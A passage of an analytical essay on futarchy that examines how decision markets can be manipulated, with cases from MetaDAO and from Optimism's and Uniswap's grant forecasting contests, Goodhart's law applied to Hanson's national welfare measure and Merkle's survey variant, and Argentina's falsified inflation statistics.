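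Many holders will not sell their pass tokens, even if they dislike the payment, because selling one means giving up the real token if the proposal passes. Someone who thinks the token is worth $1.20 would still value it at about $1.18 after the payment, so would not sell it for $1.02. An outsider could buy ordinary tokens, split them and sell the pass halves, but only if some holder is willing to sell near the current price. The attack therefore works best when the harm is small enough that optimistic holders would still rather keep their tokens.

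In the third attack, the proposer doesn't need to trade. A firm that supplies money for trading in the organisation's token asks for $500,000 to renew a contract worth $100,000. Paying that much would lower the token to $0.99, so the proposal should fail. But the firm also threatens to withdraw its money and support otherwise, which lowers the fail price to $0.965. The pass price now needs to reach only $0.984, and at $0.99 it does, so the proposal passes.

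The traders are right that paying is better than suffering the damage. The organisation would be better off with a reputation for never giving in, because then nobody would bother to threaten it, but a market that compares the two options afresh each time cannot commit to refusing. The firm may also lose little by making the threat, since it has to carry it out only if the proposal fails.

A larger margin makes all three attacks harder. The table recalculates the essay's examples with MetaDAO's usual 3%.

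| What it takes to defeat the attack | 2% margin | 3% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sales needed to make the wallet proposer do the work | 6 million tokens | 4.5 million tokens |
| Sales needed to make the $1 million transfer unprofitable | 25 million tokens | 20 million tokens |
| Threatened fall in the fail price that still isn't enough | up to 2.9% | up to 3.9% |

The essay's threat, a 3.5% fall, would narrowly fail at the higher margin. But a larger margin blocks more good proposals. A proposal that would add 2.5% to the token's value passes under a 2% margin but fails under a 3% one.

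### How far holders would mark the token down

The commenter who described the request for an overpaid job at Kleros doubted that the attacks would work in practice. If an organisation lets someone take 2% of its value, people will expect others to do the same, so its token should fall by much more than 2%. The commenter compared this to David Friedman's account of why people refuse to pay even a small tribute. Paying nothing is a clear limit that both sides recognise, but once somebody has paid, there is no obvious point at which to refuse the next demand.

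The essay's author replied that futarchy keeps a clear limit, because every proposal has to beat the same margin regardless of what passed before. Approving a bad proposal may reveal that the organisation was already easy to rob without making it any easier. The commenter answered that revealing this weakness is enough to justify selling at a discount. The author accepted that this form of selection bias can protect an organisation, but only if the weakness is likely to last, since a successful theft could instead lead holders to watch more closely or tighten the rules.

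The attacker's costs are the same whether approval causes the weakness or merely reveals it, because the loss on each token depends on what people will pay for it afterwards. Suppose they would mark it down by 5–10% in total, as the commenter would for Kleros. In the consulting example, the pass token would then be worth $0.90 to $0.95, and the attacker would lose seven to twelve cents on each token bought to hold the price at $1.02. The attack would become unprofitable once other traders had sold roughly 8 to 14 million tokens, instead of 25 million. If they sold 10 million, the attack would lose money at a 10% discount but remain profitable at 5%.

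The author adds, against the objection, that even holders who accept the larger discount may value their tokens so far above the market price that they still won't sell. The holder who thought the token was worth $1.20 would value it at $1.08 after a 10% discount, which is still above $1.02. The discount works better against threats, because it lowers the pass price without anyone having to trade against a buy wall. At the 2% margin, the supplier in the third example would have to threaten a fall of about 7–12% to get its contract, which some suppliers may be able to do.

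The discount also relies on the same selection bias that the timed marketing campaign exploits, so removing that bias would remove this protection too.

### Short sellers and gatekeepers

Short selling would let people who own no tokens oppose a proposal. A trader could borrow 1,000 tokens, split them, and sell the pass halves at $1.02. If the consulting payment goes through and the token falls to $0.98, the trader buys 1,000 tokens for $980, returns them, and keeps $40, less the cost of borrowing. If the proposal fails, the trader returns the original tokens. *Should Drift Prioritize Listing $META?*, a post on the forum of the Solana exchange Drift, argued that letting traders bet for or against META would bring more information into MetaDAO's decisions.

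More selling would raise the cost of a buy wall and could force the wallet proposer to do the promised work. It would not stop the threat, because the prices in that case are already right. Oesterheld and Conitzer's warning also applies, since someone who bets on a fall gains from getting a harmful proposal passed.

Proposers can also frighten short sellers away by being vague. In another of the essay's examples, someone requests $750,000 for a package of exchange services and keeps the details secret until approval. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the package is bad, in which case selling 1 million pass tokens at $1.02 would earn $26,000. If the package is secretly excellent, the same sale would lose $60,000. The expected result is

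0.6 × $26,000 − 0.4 × $60,000 = −$8,400.

So the sceptic doesn't trade, despite thinking the proposal is probably bad. Honest proposers sometimes have a reason to be secretive too, because they can buy pass tokens cheaply before revealing the good news. Traders therefore can't easily treat secrecy as proof of a bad proposal.

The essay's main remedy is to have gatekeepers review proposals before trading starts. They could insist on enforceable promises, reject vague requests and refuse to consider proposals that come with threats. But they could also let their own harmful proposals through and block their opponents' proposals. The author knows of no other defence that covers all the attacks, and concedes that this one replaces the risk of market manipulation with the need to trust the gatekeepers.

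MetaDAO's users already place some trust in particular people. The market approved an earlier version of the Zinc buyout, but nobody carried it out because it contained invalid instructions and no secure way to hold the buyers' money. The next version led to private talks between Zinc and MetaDAO's team, and a MetaDAO co-founder reviewed the version that finally went through. According to a disclosure document published by Blockworks, a service company directs the shared account that can upgrade MetaDAO's software. The same account has some control over how decisions are carried out.

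The sums at risk are still small. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported that decision markets controlled $50.5 million across 22 DAOs in October 2026, an average of about $2.3 million each. Larger treasuries would attract richer attackers, but they might also attract more professional traders to bet against those attackers.

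## Optimism's 2025 grant contest: funding projects by forecast

MetaDAO's traders bet on the price of a token. In 2025 Optimism, a family of linked blockchains built on Ethereum, tried something closer to Hanson's manifesto, which has people forecast an official number. Optimism gives grants in its own token, OP, to projects that might bring more money onto its blockchains, and a committee called the Grants Council normally picks the winners. That March, Optimism also let forecasters on a website run by the company Butter choose five projects from a list of 22, while the council chose five from the same list. Each winner got 100,000 OP, or about $110,000 at the $1.10 a token that Polynomial, one of the candidates, assumed in its plan.

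Forecasters estimated how much a project's deposits would grow if it received the grant. Deposits, which the industry calls total value locked, are the dollar value of the money users have placed with a project. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the official figure was the change in deposits on eleven named blockchains over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June, using seven-day averages from the data site DefiLlama. Forecasters bought UP tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low and DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. The two prices always added to 1. An UP price of 0.412 stood for growth of $41.2 million, so the scale seems to have run from zero to $100 million. The five projects with the highest average UP price over the final 24 hours won.

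The forecasters bet play money. Newcomers started with 50 tokens, and people with a record of contributing to Optimism started with more. Optimism, which discussed the design with Hanson, wanted to imitate real markets, where people who know more tend to bet more. After removing 4,122 suspected bots, Optimism counted 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades. Almost 89% of the forecasters had never taken part in Optimism's governance.

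### Forecasts nearly eight times too high

| Project | Forecast growth | Forecasters' rank | Committee's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | below 10 |
| Silo | $41.2 million | 6 | 8 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
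| Reservoir | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

The forecast deposit growth for the five winners adds up to $239 million. Their deposits grew by about $31 million, according to a reply to Optimism's findings, so a forecast of no growth would have been much closer.

Every market opened at a forecast of $50 million, and the ten highest forecasts all ended between $37 million and $59 million. Optimism suspects that the opening figure influenced people, and that play money gave them no reason to fear an inflated forecast. But betting against the inflated forecasts was very profitable in play money, and too few people did it to bring the forecasts down. On average, a DOWN token for one of the winners cost about 0.52 and eventually paid about 0.94.

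The worst error was about Rocket Pool, the favourite. Rocket Pool gives people a token called rETH in exchange for ether, Ethereum's currency, which it then locks up to earn rewards. Some people seem to have expected the grant to bring more rETH onto Optimism's blockchains. But rETH deposited with other projects counts towards those projects' totals, and Rocket Pool's own total started at zero and stayed there. A DOWN token on Rocket Pool cost about 0.41 and paid 1. A careful reading of the definition might have revealed the bargain, but the committee missed the problem too.

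The design may have discouraged sceptics from betting. In Butter's markets, only bets on the winning projects continue after the decision, according to the Uniswap Foundation's *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*, a guide to a later contest. If Optimism's contest worked the same way, a sceptic who bet that Rocket Pool would do badly could profit only if Rocket Pool won a grant.

### Market against committee

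The forecasters and the committee both picked Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the comparison depends on each side's other three picks. Deposits in the forecasters' five projects grew $32.5 million more than deposits in the committee's five. Most of that difference came from Balancer & Beets, a pair of linked token exchanges. The committee had ranked it sixth with 16 points, one point behind Reservoir. With two more points, it would have made the committee's top five, and most of the forecasters' lead would probably have disappeared.

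Optimism reports that the forecasters found the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst of any project either side picked. Five projects drawn at random would include Balancer & Beets 23% of the time, and would include both of the best performers only about 4% of the time if those two led all 22 candidates. This is some evidence of skill, though nobody proposed the test before seeing the results, and the forecasters also ranked Rocket Pool first. The two rankings overlapped considerably, with seven projects in both top tens (Optimism counted six). Chance alone would produce four or five.

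One committee member objected that the committee was a poor comparison group for the forecasters. The committee usually examines detailed grant plans and negotiates with applicants, but the member said that this time it had little more than names on a spreadsheet. The member left some votes blank and suggested comparing the forecasters with a random draw instead. An organiser replied that Optimism had advised the committee to assess the projects in its usual way, and that the committee had decided how to do it. Either way, the contest did not test forecasters against a committee doing its normal job.

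Forecasters also didn't estimate how much difference a grant would make. They estimated growth with the grant, but there was no second market for growth without it. A large project that would gain $40 million anyway would therefore beat a small one that the grant would lift from nothing to $10 million. One participant complained that this favoured mature projects, which may need the money least.

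Optimism later tried to estimate the grants' effect by comparing projects just above and just below the cutoff. In its *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, grants at first appear to raise deposits, but the effect is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier growth. The 8,514 daily observations came from only five winners and 17 other projects. The other projects were also a poor comparison group, because five of them received 100,000 OP from the committee. One of those five was Silo, which finished just below the cutoff.

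### What a candidate could gain by betting on itself

Anyone with accounts on Telegram and Farcaster, two social networks, could sign up to forecast, so members of candidate teams could bet on their own projects. On Optimism's forum, one group of participants wrote that open entry made it easy for teams to coordinate votes for themselves, but offered no evidence that any team had done so. In its findings, Optimism also mentioned strategic voting as a possible reason for the bad forecasts, but didn't say who might have done it.

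Project teams stood to gain far more from a grant than from accurate forecasting. According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), the 30 best forecasters shared 10,000 OP, with 3,000 for first place and about 180 for tenth. If a team member would have come tenth by betting honestly, giving up that prize to push up the team's own forecast would benefit the team if it raised the chance of winning a 100,000 OP grant by a fifth of a percentage point. Even someone sure of first prize would need to raise the chance by only three points. A team member would personally gain less than the full grant, since the team was supposed to spend it on attracting deposits, but would also lose very little by betting dishonestly. Forecasters had a separate stock of play tokens for each project, so overbidding on one did not use up tokens for the others.

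A small amount of trading could change the result. Polynomial finished fifth and Silo sixth, and their forecasts differed by about $36,000, or less than a tenth of 1%. A participant who had started with 100 play tokens noticed that selling a position would change the top five, and hesitated to do it. Others had several times as many tokens. Because of the 24-hour average, a trade had to affect the price for more than a few minutes to matter, but a team could watch its own market for a day.

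Fake accounts would have made this easier. Optimism rejected nearly ten suspected bots for every forecaster it accepted, but it does not say how many bots it missed. The bots' owners may have been after the prizes rather than the grants.

The near tie did not leave Silo without a grant. No project could receive two grants, so the committee replaced winners that the forecasters had already funded with the next projects on its list, and Silo received a grant from the committee.

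Before the contest opened, a community member, joanbp, asked in *Futarchy experiment* whether forecasters would try to make their own predictions come true, and so favour the projects that were easiest to hype. An organiser gave the usual reply that others profit by correcting a wrong forecast, and added that prizes would depend on actual deposits. The final forecasts were far from reality, which counts against the first part of the reply. But forecasters had little reason to inflate deposits themselves. Leaving an extra $10 million with a project for the last week would cost about $7,700 in lost interest at 4% a year, minus whatever the project paid, while first prize was worth about $3,300.

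### Deposits that come and go

A project can attract deposits by building something useful or by paying people to deposit. Venus, a losing candidate, proposed in its *Optimism Futarchy Grant* plan to give OP to depositors and to borrowers of digital dollars. Such payments can help a new lending market get started, because borrowers need deposits to borrow from. But depositors who come for the payments can leave when the payments stop, and the contest measured deposits only up to 12 June.

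A single deposit could raise the scores of two candidates. Balancer planned to spend the grant on "boosted pools", which pass their deposits on to lending services while still using them for token trading. Balancer advertised that every dollar in such a pool would add two dollars to the network's figures. The contest measured each project separately, so that dollar would add only one dollar to Balancer's own score. But Silo, another candidate, was among the lending services that received money from these pools, so the same dollar could also raise Silo's score.

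Polynomial proposed to launch a memecoin, a token with no use beyond trading and amusement, and to back its trading pools with the 100,000 OP. If a pool held $110,000 in OP and $110,000 in memecoins, and DefiLlama counted both, the pool would add $220,000 to deposits, half of it in coins the project had created. Forecasters could read this plan, and Polynomial won a grant.

None of these methods would require a forecaster to lie. Someone who expected Polynomial's memecoin to raise the figure was right to forecast a higher one. The winners got their grants in the spring, regardless of their deposits in June, so they had little reason to cheat later except to protect their reputation. They had a stronger incentive to present a plan that would persuade forecasters.

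The dollar value of deposits also changes with the prices of the deposited tokens. If a project holds 10,000 ether and the price of ether rises from $2,000 to $2,500, its deposits grow by $5 million even if nobody adds anything. The commenter who compared forecast and actual growth therefore asked Optimism to publish the results in ether and euros as well.

Such movements could easily hide the effect of a grant. Optimism estimated that the committee's median growth grant that season brought in $3.67 of deposits per OP, and its best brought in $44. At those rates, 100,000 OP would attract $367,000 or $4.4 million. Forecasts for the winners averaged $48 million, so forecasters must have been either predicting mostly growth from other causes or just staying near the opening figure.

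Even Optimism's estimates of deposits per OP depend on disputed choices. GFX Labs pointed out on the forum that the analysis measured growth at a project called Bedrock from 20 March, although Bedrock received no OP until 29 May. The analysis also divided that growth by the whole grant of 235,000 OP, when Bedrock had received only 94,000. Correcting the grant amount alone raises the result from $5.43 to $13.59 per OP. A committee member complained that another project, Spark, had about $400 million available on Optimism's blockchains but got credit for little of it. An Optimism employee answered that Spark's figure was $20 million because the rest was idle, and the standard definition excludes idle money. The contest avoided such disputes by fixing a formula beforehand, but few forecasters seem to have noticed that under this formula Rocket Pool got no credit for rETH deposited elsewhere.

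### A second contest, with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large token exchange, ran a contest with real money in July 2025. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) describes how forecasters used digital dollars to bet on the lending services Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus. The service with the highest forecast of deposits on Unichain, Uniswap's own blockchain, would win $100,000. Trading ran from 7 to 11 July, and the bets were to settle on 10 August.

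Morpho won the $100,000 grant. Forecasters traded a total of $70,000, less than the grant itself, and Morpho's deposits averaged $207 million over 30 days (Walsh, 2025, *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*). Walsh does not give the forecast, so we cannot tell from the deposits whether real money made forecasters more accurate. The foundation also lists a separate $250,000 campaign to encourage lending through Morpho on Unichain, which makes the grant's effect hard to isolate.

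Using real money makes it more expensive for a team to bid up its own forecast, but perhaps not expensive enough to deter it. A team that spent $20,000 on its own tokens at twice their eventual value would lose $10,000, a tenth of the grant. In a market with only $70,000 of trading, that purchase might well decide the winner.

The new measure used a 30-day average, which is harder to inflate with a brief deposit than a seven-day one. But the contest compared total deposits instead of growth, which favoured services that were already large. It also counted borrowed money, as Uniswap Foundation's *About the Conditional Funding Markets (CFM) category* specifies. Someone could deposit $100, borrow $80 against it, deposit the $80, borrow $64 against that, and so on, adding almost $500 to the service's total with only $100 of their own money. This would cost them the difference between the interest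 paid on the loans and the interest earned on the deposits.

The foundation planned a second round in August with two grants of $400,000, but its update of 30 September reports results only for the first. In its findings, Optimism had recommended that any repeat use real money, more projects and a longer measurement period. According to L2BEAT's *Governance Review 81*, however, Optimism let those running each programme choose the grants for the first half of 2026. *Evolution*, Optimism's summary of what it has learned about making decisions, now assigns questions of prediction to experts, who decide through councils and boards.

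## Futarchy's national welfare measure as a target

Optimism's forecasters predicted one project's deposits over 84 days. Under futarchy, traders would predict a single number measuring a whole country's welfare far into the future, and their predictions would determine which policies become law. Hanson calls this number GDP+ because it starts from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. His simplest version averages the square root of each year's GDP over all future years, with each year counting a few percent less than the one before.

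Another version of the welfare measure takes the square root of each citizen group's output and adds up the results, which favours poorer groups. An extra $21 billion raises the root from 10 to 11 for a group that produces $100 billion, but only from 20 to about 20.5 for a group that produces $400 billion. A legislature could also add lifespan, leisure, happiness, the environment or even "cultural prowess" to the measure.

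### From a number to a law

The legislature could vote to revise the formula for national welfare. Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 1 and traders bet by buying tickets that pay in shares of a stock index fund. If the agencies that record the results eventually put the measure at 0.127, each ticket pays 0.127 of a share.

Hanson gives sample rules for proposing and passing bills. Anyone could pay $100,000 to propose a bill, and the government would pay back ten times that amount if the bill passed. A bill would pass if the market forecast of welfare with the bill exceeded the forecast without it by at least twice the usual gap between offers to buy and offers to sell, in each of two consecutive weeks.

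Another market could forecast welfare as the legislature will define it a year later, and veto the bill if the forecast clearly showed a fall. This would let people who spot a mistake in the formula bet that the legislature will correct it.

Most decisions are too small to noticeably change a national welfare measure. Hanson would therefore let the main markets approve general policies that use narrower measures. One such policy might be to build any stadium that traders expect to raise regional welfare.

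### Honest forecasts, disappointing laws

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when people use it for control, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

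The problem can arise even if nobody cheats. If a basketball coach picks players by height alone, the tallest candidate will probably be a better player than average but not the best one available. Selecting for a high score also selects for whatever makes the score too high, which *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart.

Suppose a country is considering 1,000 proposals. Their true effects on welfare average zero, with a standard deviation of $1 billion. The official measure overlooks some effects and overstates others, so

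measured gain = true gain + error.

The errors are independent of the true gains and follow the same bell curve. Traders have no stakes and forecast the measured gains perfectly. The best-scoring proposal will then have a measured gain of about $4.6 billion on average. Since true gains and errors have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

E[true gain | measured gain = m] = m/2.

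The country therefore actually gains about $2.3 billion. This is much more than it would gain by choosing at random, and about 70% of the $3.2 billion it would gain from the truly best proposal.

Futarchy would pass every proposal whose measured gain meets a set minimum, not only the top one. If the proposals don't conflict and any measured gain is enough, about 500 pass and the country gains $282 billion in total, but a quarter of those that pass do harm. If the minimum is $2 billion, 79 pass and 4% of those do harm, but the total gain falls to $104 billion.

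A government that knew how large the errors were could halve every forecast to get a realistic estimate, but this would not change how the bills rank or which ones have a forecast above zero. If the bar is zero, the same bills would pass. The correction changes decisions only if the government knows that some kinds of proposal have larger errors than others.

The result also depends on how common extreme errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of errors.

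For example, suppose one proposal in 1,000, on average, also exploits a flaw that adds $10 billion to the measure and nothing to welfare. A list of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such proposal, which would almost certainly score highest. The winner's average measured gain rises to about $8 billion, while its average true gain falls to about $1 billion. If exploiting the flaw also did $3 billion of unmeasured damage, choosing the top scorer would on average leave the country about $0.9 billion worse off.

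### Bills written for the formula

Flaws that large may be rare among proposals that people write for other reasons, but people who could profit from one have a reason to look for it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a critique of futarchy that imagines a law requiring people to spend an hour a day giving each other $100 bills. The law in this caricature wouldn't raise measured production, because national accounts don't count gifts. But they do count paid cleaning, and they leave out the cleaning people do in their own homes.

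Suppose a law made each of 100 million households pay a neighbour $100 a week for cleaning, and clean for another neighbour at the same price. Homes would be no cleaner, but GDP would rise by $520 billion a year, or 1.7% in a $30 trillion economy. The square root of GDP would rise by about 0.9%. GDP normally rises with welfare because people mostly pay for things they want, but this law would make them pay for something they don't want.

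A company that charged a 2% fee to handle the payments would collect $10.4 billion a year. It could propose the law without placing a bet. The price would be right, so other traders would have nothing to correct. A trader who thought the law was absurd would still lose money by betting that it would not raise GDP.

Hanson's sample fee gives proposers a small stake in whether their bill passes. Someone who pays $100,000 to propose a bill gets $1 million back if it passes, so proposing is profitable on average when the chance of success is above 10%. This encourages people to look for useful laws, but it rewards them equally for finding loopholes.

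An interest group can also lobby to change the formula, as Buterin warned. Suppose film studios persuade the legislature to count each dollar of film production as two dollars, for its cultural value. They then propose a subsidy that adds $6 billion of film production but reduces production in other industries by $10 billion, a net loss of $4 billion. The measure counts the films as $12 billion, so it rises by $2 billion before any square root is taken, and the subsidy passes.

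Hanson discusses a blunter version, in which legislators who want a certain road change the formula to add a large bonus if the road is built. He suggests that courts could strike down such terms, much as they stop tax laws from singling out individuals. A court would find the film studios' change harder to reject, since it doesn't name a policy and Hanson himself lists cultural prowess as a possible part of welfare. He also suggests that a government could appease groups powerful enough to overthrow it by giving more weight to outcomes they favour.

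Another danger is that the legislature could change the formula after people have bet. Hanson's main protection is to make agencies keep calculating every old definition until the bets on it have settled. But if a formula covers all future years, they would have to do this forever. He therefore suggests combining this year's welfare with total welfare as the legislature will define it next year. If this year counts for 5%, the other 95% of a bet's value depends on definitions that the legislature can still change. Traders would then have to forecast lobbying as well as welfare, and lobbyists could bet on their own success.

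### Broad measures, revisions and votes

One of Hanson's answers is to include everything important in the measure, even things that agencies can measure only roughly. He notes that teachers paid by test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a flat salary can work better. Traders, by contrast, put no hidden effort into the outcome and care little about risk, so he sees no reason to leave out a noisy indicator. For instance, the government could value attractive city centres by having several independent commissions rank them and using the median ranking.

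Hanson is right that random errors don't affect traders' forecasts, since traders cannot predict the error if a commission is as likely to overrate a city as to underrate it. But predictable errors do affect forecasts. The people who write the bills, rather than the traders, are in the teachers' position. A property developer can study what the commissions like and propose rebuilding city centres to match, whatever the residents think.

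Rethink Priorities argues that a measure cannot easily be both complete and hard to influence. GDP and life expectancy are fairly hard to distort but leave out much of what people value. Happiness surveys cover more, but a company could run campaigns that change what people mean when they rate their happiness seven out of ten. In reply to a similar worry, Hanson says that distorting the measure affects a decision only if traders expect the distortion under one option and not the other. That condition is hard to meet for someone secretly falsifying statistics, as Argentina's government did. But a company that profits from a law would naturally meet it, because it would have a reason to advertise the law's benefits only if it passed.

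Another answer is that the legislature can revise the measure when people find mistakes. It could start with GDP and consider changes one at a time, comparing the decisions each version would lead to. In the cleaning example, the legislature could count housework whether or not anyone pays for it. If traders expected this change within a year, the false gain in GDP would not affect prices in the veto market. But the market would block the law only if traders clearly expected welfare to fall, and they might not, because the law mostly moves money from households to a payment company. If the law passed, the company would have $10.4 billion a year at stake in preventing the correction.

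The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz worried that a legislature would define the measure badly. He preferred a system he called predictocracy, in which markets forecast whether people will later judge each policy to be good. Hanson replied that case-by-case judgments contain errors too. He compared choosing a formula to drawing a curve through scattered data points, where noisier data call for a simpler curve. That is a good reason to distrust snap judgments about individual bills. However, the analogy is imperfect because interest groups will write new bills to suit whatever formula the legislature adopts, while drawing a curve doesn't change the data.

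Hanson also points out that existing politics has the same problem. *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* answers the writer Sunil Suri's argument that futarchy would build Goodhart's law into government. Hanson writes that any system must have something that determines who and what wins, and that democracies already reward politicians for winning votes, a measure politicians already try to game.

Rethink Priorities considers a related defence, that having no explicit measure might be even worse, and mostly rejects it. It imagines American colleges that try only to improve their place in an official ranking. They might pay people to apply so they could reject more applicants, or hire random people as faculty to teach one tiny class. The ranking committee could keep improving its formula, but if it switched to graduates' earnings, colleges might close every department except engineering and computer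 science.

Unlike a ranking committee, voters don't have to say in advance what they will count. They can throw out a government for passing the cleaning law even if the law isn't bad by any formula. They can also throw one out for a recession it didn't cause, or reward it for a popular policy that does harm. Hanson wants to prevent this kind of mistake, and futarchy would reduce the harm from voters' mistaken beliefs about policy. But politicians would still compete for votes while defining the measure, so the incentive to game elections would remain, and the formula could be gamed too.

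### Asking citizens how their year went

Ralph Merkle, a co-inventor of public key cryptography, wanted to remove politicians from the definition altogether. Merkle (2016), in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, proposed that every citizen rate the past year from 0 to 1. The average rating in year i is that year's annual welfare, A(i). The number on which people bet, W(i), also takes in later years:

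W(i) = 0.05 × A(i) + 0.95 × W(i + 1).

Anyone could propose a bill, and it would pass if, for one week, the market expected the national welfare measure, W, to be higher with the bill than without it. The government would keep counting people after they died, at 0 or at a number they had chosen in advance, so that the system would favor policies that keep people alive.

Adding up citizens' ratings of their own year, from 0 to 1, gives special interests no weights to lobby for, but citizens gain by exaggerating. In *Merkle's Futarchy*, Hanson argues that a citizen's best strategy is almost surely to report only 0 or 1. Suppose a bill would spoil the year for ten people, who honestly lower their ratings from 0.6 to 0.4, and improve it for three people, who raise theirs from 0 to 1. The ratings fall by 2 and rise by 3, so the bill passes. Once the ten notice this, they will use the extremes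 too. Hanson expects the rating to become a yes-or-no vote on whether life has been good, which he thinks strong emotions could easily distort.

The 5% weight can also determine whether a policy passes. Rethink Priorities worries about policies that help for 20 years and then do harm for a century, because few bettors are patient enough to bet against them. Under Merkle's formula, such a policy could pass even if every bettor were perfectly patient. If it raised ratings by 0.1 for 20 years and lowered them by 0.1 for the next 100, W would rise by about 0.03. With a weight of 1%, W would fall by about 0.03. Merkle suggests that a society might prefer the longer view, but people who gain in the first 20 years would have a reason to oppose lowering the weight.

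Hanson also objects to how much the market could change. Merkle would let it choose judges, alter the rules for passing bills and perhaps even modify the welfare measure, if traders expected the new measure to produce better results under the original one. Hanson had barred the market from changing the basic rules or the definition of welfare because he feared self-justifying changes.

Suppose citizens' ratings average 0.7, and a proposal would replace all surveys from next year on with a fixed score of 1. If existing bets settle on the new scores, W will be 0.70 without the change and 0.985 with it, so the market approves it. If agencies must keep calculating the original ratings, the change does not raise W. In *Merkle's Futarchy*, Hanson said it wasn't clear that Merkle had adopted this protection. In the summary of a 2021 revision of his paper, Merkle describes the measure as unmodifiable,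 but elsewhere in the paper he still finds it hard to justify banning changes that the market favours.

Merkle himself warned that the wording of the survey would influence the answers, and that the system would have a strong incentive to get everyone to report 1, the highest score. His "nightmare scenario" is a government that stimulates the pleasure centres of citizens' brains until they care about nothing else. He suggested making some parts of the survey unchangeable and lowering the welfare score when anyone corrupts the vote.

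Hanson also conceded that his measure gives foreigners no value, so the system would pursue a war that killed only foreigners if it benefited citizens. His proposal lets the legislature decide how much foreigners count. It might, for example, count any person in the world at 10% of a citizen and people in allied countries at 50%.

### Smaller measures for the US government

Hanson says in *Merkle's Futarchy* that he is more comfortable with measures tied to an organisation's purpose, such as attendance for a conference or market price for an investment. The latter resembles MetaDAO's use of its token. His 2026 proposals for the US government, in *Federal Futarchy*, mostly take this approach. In one of them, though, markets would estimate how each major bill or executive order would affect a standard set of national figures, including GDP, share prices, unemployment, lifespans and satisfaction.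 Separate forecasts avoid a dispute over how to weight the figures, but officials then have to decide what to do when the forecasts conflict.

Another drawback of national figures is that few individual decisions would change them much. *Federal Futarchy* recommends using markets for decisions whose options would change the expected outcome by more than about 1%. For GDP, that is roughly $300 billion a year, which few bills could achieve. The other proposals therefore use narrower figures. Markets could forecast a project's cost and completion date under different managers, a new employee's later evaluations, or the energy that a particular project would save. They could also forecast how each agency's main decisions would affect a measure chosen for that agency. These figures respond more clearly to individual decisions, but they are easier to improve without improving welfare, as the table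 illustrates.

| Agency | Hanson's measure | A way to improve it without serving the public |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Crime rates | Make crimes harder to report |
| Prisons | Reoffending | Fill places with people unlikely to reoffend |
| Medical | Clients' lifespans | Turn away the sickest patients |
| Transport | Passengers carried and prices | Close quiet routes and crowd busy ones |

Mistakes show up sooner in small, frequent decisions. If prisons chosen for low reoffending start selecting easy cases, researchers could discover it within a few years and compare the results with those of prisons run in the usual way. A national measure that averages over decades allows no such early test. Rethink Priorities opposes spending charitable resources on promoting futarchy but considers some limited uses promising, such as giving voters market forecasts as extra information.

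A narrower measure doesn't remove traders' stakes. Hanson has suggested judging the Federal Reserve's interest rate changes by their effects on GDP and employment. A reader of *Federal Futarchy* objected that almost everyone has a financial stake in what the Federal Reserve does. Many of the people with the most money to bet also own shares, which often rise when interest rates fall, so their stakes would tend to push the forecasts in the same direction.

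## Argentina's altered statistics, and other tampering with the measure that settles a payment

A country can pass bad laws by aiming at a welfare measure even if it records the measure honestly. A cruder danger is that somebody changes the record. The people who produce a bet's settlement measure, the recorded number or report that determines who gets paid, may have money at stake. From 2007 Argentina's government controlled the office that calculated inflation and growth while it owed money on debts tied to both. The evidence that it falsified the inflation figures is strong. The growth dispute was about whether it had used a convenient method, and English judges ordered Argentina to pay about €1.33 billion.

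### A third of the real inflation rate

Annual inflation in Argentina passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the national statistics office, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. It had already tried to identify the shops whose prices the office sampled, according to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021). Official inflation stayed below 9.7% during 2007, although expected inflation in surveys reached 30% by the end of the year.

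*Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) compares the official inflation figures with prices on supermarket websites. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, software recorded the price of everything that Argentina's largest supermarket sold online. Cavallo averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, and combined the categories using the official weights. Online prices rose by an average of 20.1% a year, while the official index for the same kinds of goods rose by 8.4%.

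He also tested the method on supermarkets in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where its results came close to the official averages. In Chile the online figure was 3.0% and the official one 3.2%. Even in Venezuela, where prices were rising faster than in Argentina, the online figure was 27.4% and the official one 29.4%.

The gap between Argentina's online and official inflation remained when Cavallo used a second supermarket or looked only at goods under price controls. It also remained when he priced 45 products matched to the official basket of basic foods. The basket's cost rose 91% by online prices and 31% by official figures. When striking farmers blocked roads in March 2008, food prices jumped online, but the official cost of the basket did not reflect the increase.

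Over longer periods, official inflation rose and fell at about the same times as online inflation. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of the online rate each day. This suggests to him that officials left the thousands of individual prices alone and altered the final totals, which only a handful of people saw.

Such consistent tampering might harm a decision market less than its size suggests. If one policy would bring 12% inflation and another 18%, official figures of 4% and 6% would still rank them correctly. But the gap would shrink from six points to two, so a rule that requires a minimum gap might not pick the better policy. The ranking could also reverse if officials hid inflation only under the policy they favoured.

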